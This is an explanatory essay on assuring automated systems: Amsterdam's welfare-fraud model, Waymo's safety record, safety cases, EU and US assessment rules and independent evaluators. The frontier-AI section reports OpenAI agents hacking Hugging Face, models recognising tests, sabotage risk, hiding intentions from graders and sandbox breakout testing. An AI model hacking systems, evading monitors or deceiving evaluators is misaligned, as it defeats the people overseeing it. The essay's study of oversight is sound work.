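After the childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam tried to show that a Dutch authority could use an algorithm to look for welfare fraud while treating applicants fairly. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. The city explained in its public algorithm register that the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and that an employee would check its selections. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias.

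According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, those tests found that the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which reduced the differences on the old data. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 live applications, and the system was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead.

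One likely reason is that the old data came from past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so a correction that balanced those cases would not necessarily balance new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in every group. In a pilot with 800 women and 800 men, all honest, the observed rates could still differ by four percentage points. If the city compared a nationality with 100 applicants to the other 1,500, the difference could be eight points. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't rule one out for a small group.

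The city dropped the Smart Check model. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of it and data from the pilot. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which presents their project, the city had found the system neither fair nor effective. Debates about Smart Check have mostly been about bias, but effectiveness matters too, because even a perfectly fair model would have been pointless if it did not help caseworkers find the right applications.

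Some residents had opposed the project long before the pilot. Members of the city's Participation Council, in which benefit recipients and their advocates advise on welfare policy, told officials that they did not want the system because it cast suspicion on people who ask for help. Reweighting the data could not have changed that. The city listened to them but went ahead.

The Smart Check pilot served its purpose, because the city had decided to judge the model on live cases before adopting it and stopped when the results were bad. The process was weaker earlier, when officials measured several kinds of fairness, which can conflict, before they could answer residents who asked whether the city should build the model at all. Going back to caseworkers does not guarantee fair treatment either, since they can also be biased in choosing whom to investigate.

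### Waymo's crash record

Before Waymo had driven many miles without a human driver, its safety evidence came largely from simulation and supervised driving. In 2021 its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

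Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the government, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read several companies' reports on driverless and supervised cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the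 police. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo's figure for injury crashes | IIHS figure for all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% lower | 76% lower |
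| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% lower | Not studied |

The first three columns of figures come from Waymo and run to March 2026. The last column comes from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven little in Austin.

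Waymo's safety results in San Francisco depend heavily on the benchmark. Its cars had about the same injury rate there as in Austin, but the human drivers it compares them with crash more than twice as often in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts each city's benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. This makes sense for a taxi service that works in dense districts, but it also makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the low IIHS figure for the city.

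Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. This correction is debatable, but without it the overall benchmark would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% below the benchmark, compared with 82% with the correction.

Other critics object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that Waymo's results mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that its benchmark measures the effect on today's roads. That is a fair thing to measure, but a city that could instead promote safer human-driven cars needs a tougher benchmark. In a 2024 study, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's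 cars with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. This suggests that newer equipment explains little of the difference, though Waymo took part in the study.

There isn't yet enough data to conclude much about deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in the earlier mileage calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcyclist. No one can calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage.

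### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin and Atlanta recorded Waymo cars driving past while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo updated its software by mid-November and in December formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January Austin's schools had counted 23 violations, some of them after the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children ride the buses, and the company refused.

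Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, based on federal investigators' preliminary findings. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had behaved safely until a person gave it wrong information. STPA looks for this sort of feedback error, which a test of the driving software alone would have missed.

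In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update for school bus safety had worked. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents, because the count also depends on the length of the period and the number of cars on the road. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March and that the regulator has not reached a finding.

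Waymo's safety chief told CBS News in January that none of the incidents had caused a collision and that the company's cars were better around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since Austin's schools had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. An outsider would need the rate of illegal passes per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers to check his claim, but he said only that the cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

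None of the incidents appears in the crash record, so they don't contradict it. A regulator who looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to act until a car hit a child. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised total figures for making such unusual cases seem less important.

### Testing with users as a routine

Most of these studies were one-off projects, and several came years after the system's release. In 2024, NIST set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to make tests with people a regular part of evaluation. Nonnecke (2024), in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, describes ARIA's aim as independent assessment of risks to society in realistic scenarios.

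ARIA tests each application at three levels. Testers first check whether it can do what its developers claim, then red-teamers try to make it break its rules, and finally ordinary users work with it under everyday conditions. The pilot used three harmless tasks for chatbots: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular diets, and giving accurate travel advice.

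The pilot's main product was a method for scoring its results, the Contextual Robustness Index. It combines the judgements of people who read the conversations with answers from the users, and an evaluator can trace the total score back to its parts. NIST's 2025 report on the pilot presents the scores as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of products.

NIST uses a plot twist in place of information that a chatbot must not reveal, so members of the public can safely try to extract it. The drawback is that people who want to know how a series ends may not behave like people frightened by a headache. This matters because the biggest losses in the Oxford trial were in how people described their symptoms and what they did with the answer.

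## The safety case and who checks it

By now the hospital could have a test on 200 patients, a proof about lactate, a hazard analysis and records from the wards. It still has to decide whether to switch the alert on, and a set of good results can easily lack a result that the decision depends on. Safety engineers connect their evidence to such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

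A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the alert misses at most 20% of sepsis patients". Evidence can be a test result, a proof or a record. An argument is the reasoning from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

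### A short argument for the sepsis alert

The hospital's top claim might be that ward patients are safer with the alert than without it, and that the remaining risks are acceptable. Suppose this claim rests on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The alert misses at most 20% of sepsis patients | 30 misses in 200 fresh cases, so an upper limit of 19.8% | Doctors disagree about some diagnoses |
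| A higher lactate value never lowers the score | A proof for all values in the stated ranges | The laboratory may send a wrong value |
| Staff learn within 10 minutes that the laboratory feed is down | Engineers cut the feed 50 times, and the warning appeared each time | Real faults may differ from a cut feed |
| **Nurses act on correct alerts (weakest link)** | They acted on 15 of 17 in a one-month trial | Few cases, and nurses knew about the trial |
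| The hospital notices if the alert gets worse | The running score of missed cases | Chart reviews arrive two months late |

Nurses ignored two of 17 alerts. The exact binomial method gives an upper limit of 33% for that rate, so nurses might be ignoring a third of correct alerts and acting on only 11 or 12 a month. If they had also stopped looking for sepsis themselves, patients would be hardly better off than without the alert. The hospital would therefore learn more from a longer trial with nurses than from another 200 stored records.

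Small doubts about individual claims also add up. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of the five claims would need 99% confidence to keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5%, and that would still account only for sampling error.

The argument can also have a gap even if all the evidence is sound. All five claims could be true and the top claim still false, because none of them sets a limit on how much harm comes to the roughly 96 patients a month whom the alert flags by mistake. Some of these patients will get antibiotics they don't need. A reviewer can find this gap only by asking whether the five claims are enough to establish the top claim.

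### The stages of AMLAS

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument and the documents that support it.

The team begins with scoping, which means deciding which safety requirements from the hazard analysis the model has to meet. On the ward, somebody who can treat the patient must know about the sepsis in time, and the laboratory, the model and the nurse all help make that happen. The model's part might be to flag at least 80% of sepsis patients before a doctor orders treatment.

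Next, the team rewrites that share as performance and robustness requirements that a developer can test. A performance requirement might limit the miss rate, and a robustness requirement might apply the same limit when a blood result arrives an hour late. The team also has to explain why meeting these requirements would fulfil the model's part in preventing the hazard.

In the data stage, the team must show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If very few of the training patients came from a minority group, the team has to record this and explain why it is acceptable, or collect more data. In the learning stage, developers document why they chose the type of model and its settings, and check the model on internal test data.

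The next stage is verification, in which people sufficiently independent of the model's developers test it on data the developers have not seen. This stage also includes proofs. The last stage, deployment, covers how the model works inside the larger system, including what happens when it receives bad inputs and how staff will notice that the assumptions of the earlier stages no longer hold. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

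AMLAS requires people to write down decisions they would otherwise leave unrecorded. It does not specify an acceptable miss rate. It also covers only the learned component, so it leaves out the weakest part of the hospital's argument. York has separate guidance for the rest of the system.

### The BIG argument

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, also at York, fit these pieces into a broader argument in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as putting more effort into larger risks.

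The top claim in the safety case is that using the system for its purpose is ethically acceptable. This claim draws on earlier work led by Zoë Porter, who built an argument from four principles used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports all four. Claims about the whole system come below the ethical claims, and claims about the model come below those. A team can use AMLAS for the claims about the model.

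The order changes what the evidence has to show. In the earlier example, the alert missed 19.5% of all sepsis patients but 60% of those in a minority group. It could meet its overall limit and still fail the justice claim, which concerns how benefits and risks are distributed among the people affected. That claim also covers patients without sepsis, who risk unnecessary treatment and gain nothing from the alert that day. They might accept this because they could have sepsis next time, but the hospital would have to make that argument and ask them.

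The hospital has to state in the argument how much inequality it considers acceptable, so critics can find its answer. The argument does not settle whether that answer is right. Habli and colleagues illustrate the approach with examples. These help a team write such a case, but they are not evidence that hospitals with one make better decisions.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The BIG argument also covers general-purpose systems, for which evidence is harder to find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that the advanced models of that time were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more capable models, developers would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one.

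Incapability is the easiest of these claims to test, but developers are becoming less able to make it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could not credibly argue that its agents lacked the skill to break into a company. The other claims are harder to support because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

Anthropic tried to make such an argument in 2025, in a report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the company's work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a published talk about the report, recounts that reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. The company has committed to similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. Reviewers can check the steps of an argument like this, even though neither they nor the developer can measure the risk as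 a failure rate.

OpenAI set out its own approach on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training by reinforcement learning, which cover three areas:

- **Alignment.** Developers should review their training data, penalise models that cheat on tasks, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions.
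- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, using partly trained versions of the newest models.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. Developers should store records of what the agents did so that nobody can alter them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists rules for managers: written dissents before a run, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and public disclosure afterwards. He thinks the plan would be a great improvement, but doubts that all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

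His doubt is justified because safeguards are only evidence, and a safety case also needs an argument that they are enough. OpenAI itself called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also left out what happens after training, when staff and customers use the model.

By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to customers. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group will see.

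Later that month, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry work this way. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed agreed limits on capability. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The article also reports that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. Under such a scheme, a developer's own figure could determine whether it needs a new safety case.

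### When the safety case is only paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had completed the year before for the Ministry of Defence. In 2009 the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

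He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger. But the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they saw their job as documenting that. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

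Nancy Leveson objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. The table for the sepsis alert is open to her objection. It lists claims with a reason to believe each, and the missing claim about false alarms is easy to overlook.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the safety case a "risk case", making it shorter, and having the people who operate the equipment write it and keep it up to date. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a method in which reviewers attach specific doubts, called defeaters, to the argument, and the team must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the alert, a nurse could add the defeater "we silence it when we are short of staff". OpenAI's written dissents could serve a similar purpose if the people who approve a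 run have to answer them.

Timing matters at least as much. If the hospital commissions the safety case after signing the contract, everyone involved knows that the hospital needs it to conclude the system is safe. A team is in a better position to reject a system if it writes down beforehand what would make it do so, as Amsterdam was when it dropped its welfare model.

None of this helps much if managers don't want to hear bad news. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He blames the company's culture and its rush from launch to launch, rather than a missing rule, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's account, but few people outside the company could know better how the reports related to launch decisions.

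### Which systems need an outside assessor in Europe

Under the AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system. The Act does not require a safety case by that name, although the technical documentation contains much of the same material. The 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, postponed these requirements.

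| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | An outside body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain other EU laws, such as medical devices | Usually an outside body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

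A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. A company that sells software that screens job applicants can therefore certify it without outside review, though the authorities may investigate later.

The outside bodies are called notified bodies, and a national authority must designate each one. They review the provider's documents and quality management, can examine the data, and must run their own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. They may not do consulting that conflicts with their independence. Biometric providers can avoid this outside review only by following harmonised standards, most of which don't exist yet. If the committee finishes the standards in time, fewer of these systems will need an outside check.

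A sepsis alert informs decisions about diagnosis and treatment, so EU medical device law would probably require a notified body to assess it even without the AI Act. That law already applies, so the maker cannot wait until 2028 to comply. The AI Act will add requirements on matters such as data, logging and human oversight.

### What the assessment companies sell

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. One follows the AI Act's procedure for biometric systems, but only as a pilot. BSI is still working towards designation as a notified body, so the scheme can prepare companies for the legal assessment but cannot yet replace it. The German company DEKRA is at a similar stage. The Dutch authorities accredited it in March, but no designation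 has been announced.

Another scheme tests finished applications built on language models, checking for things like correct answers and toxic language. It covers the customer's own data, prompts and filters, which a test of the underlying model would miss. The third scheme examines how a company manages the risks of a particular product. Companies that pass get a certificate and the "BSI Mark of Trust".

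Like an audit of quality management, this mark concerns the company's procedures, though a buyer could easily take it to mean that the product is safe. Biometric Update sensibly advises buyers to ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, and who will recognise the certificate. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation, but BSI sells such validation, so the figure is best read as market research.

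The British government that left office in 2026 wanted this business to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's market for AI assurance, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall. Independent firms are a small part of the market. The roadmap's plans included a professional standard for assessors and an £11 million fund for new methods.

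Requiring assessors to prove their competence is a sensible place to start, because a certificate is of little use if anyone can issue it. But the size of the assessment market is a poor measure of success. Assessors could earn a great deal by certifying every AI product in Britain, but if they never refused a certificate, having one wouldn't help buyers tell which products were safe.

### American laws and a voluntary accord

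American states have experimented with outside assessment for several years, and so has New York City. Its 2021 law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites it as an example of a law probably too narrow to change what employers do. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

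According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, Connecticut created a pilot programme in June 2026 for independent verification organisations, which will assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt something similar to SB 315, Illinois's measure on frontier models, and to override state laws on the same risks. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release.

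The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company or what counts as independent. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might examine controls it helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from the rules she wants, such as minimum qualifications. Her criticism is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading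 the accord.

Companies may write the missing definitions themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has also called for international standards for measuring capabilities and reporting incidents, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that these would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release.

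### What outside assessors are allowed to see

An assessor can test only what the developer provides. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

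After the accord, OpenAI gave some outsiders much more. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not make them do it.
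- They have not tried to do it while employees used them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to how reviewers should examine a safety case. Each claim could be false, and Apollo gets training data, unreleased models and monitoring records to check it. Together, the claims also do not cover the possibility that a model causes harm without intending to subvert anyone, which Apollo's reviewers would need to consider.

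The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed.

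Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short of that, since the evaluators can't read internal messages and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the agreements as better than nothing, and they are a clear improvement on giving evaluators four days with a finished model.

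Relations between employees and assessors were already tense. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company insists that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers say they acted within their duties. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who are unsure what they may say to an assessor will probably say less.

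### Who pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just within the limit when they were well above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

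The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than an assessor's judgement that a language model's safeguards are sufficient, because someone else can measure the pollution again the next day. This difference makes it easier for an assessor of language models to be lenient.

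Evaluators can also depend on AI companies in ways that don't involve money. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic come from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products. Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have met the people they assess.

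Rules can still reduce the problem. A regulator could choose the assessor, or companies could pay into a common fund that covers assessments. Developers could also commit to publishing every assessment they commission, since a developer that can withhold bad reports will tend to publish only the good ones.

### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, NIST's framework and a Swiss consumer label, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a certificate for deployed systems, based on measured benefits as well as risks and issued by a body with no conflict of interest. It would have several tiers, so a company could start with modest evidence and earn a higher grade as its evidence improved.

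They expect buyers to drive adoption. SOC 2, an American standard for reports on data security, is voluntary, but suppliers had to adopt it once large customers began to demand it. Investors might help too. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with better responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

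Epic's sepsis model and the Oxford chatbot trial showed why it is important to measure outcomes, but doing so takes a long time. Suppose the hospital could randomly assign individual patients to have the alert or not. It would need about 330 sepsis cases, or 17 months, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of patients who get timely help. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%, it would need about 5,200 cases, which would take one hospital almost 22 years.

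Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the feasibility objection by saying that leading companies already have most of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and need only standardise and verify it. That answer works for the lowest tier, but it weakens their main argument. These records mostly describe how a model behaves or what a company does, and they criticise existing schemes for relying on this kind of evidence. A certificate at the lowest tier could therefore look much like those buyers can already get.

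Tiers also need a firm minimum. The paper models its tiers on LEED, a rating system for green buildings in which points for saving water can make up for a poor score on energy. Points for transparency should not make up for missed sepsis patients. The paper does include a minimum standard for risk, but someone would have to set it for each use, and nobody has set one for sepsis alerts.

The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes certification, and no independent evidence yet shows that certificates improve AI products. SOC 2 shows that buyers can make a voluntary scheme spread, but it examines a company's controls, so its spread is not evidence that a scheme based on outcomes would work.

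The proposal's best idea for hospitals is to use their power as buyers. Several hospitals could jointly hire an assessor, pay the same fee whatever the result, and refuse to buy any sepsis alert whose maker withholds its test data or won't allow a silent trial on the hospitals' wards. They could do this without a new law and without waiting for the AI Act's postponed deadlines. Pooling their patients would also produce evidence sooner. Ten hospitals that each see 20 sepsis cases a month could run the study of timely help in about seven weeks, though the study of deaths would still take more than two years.
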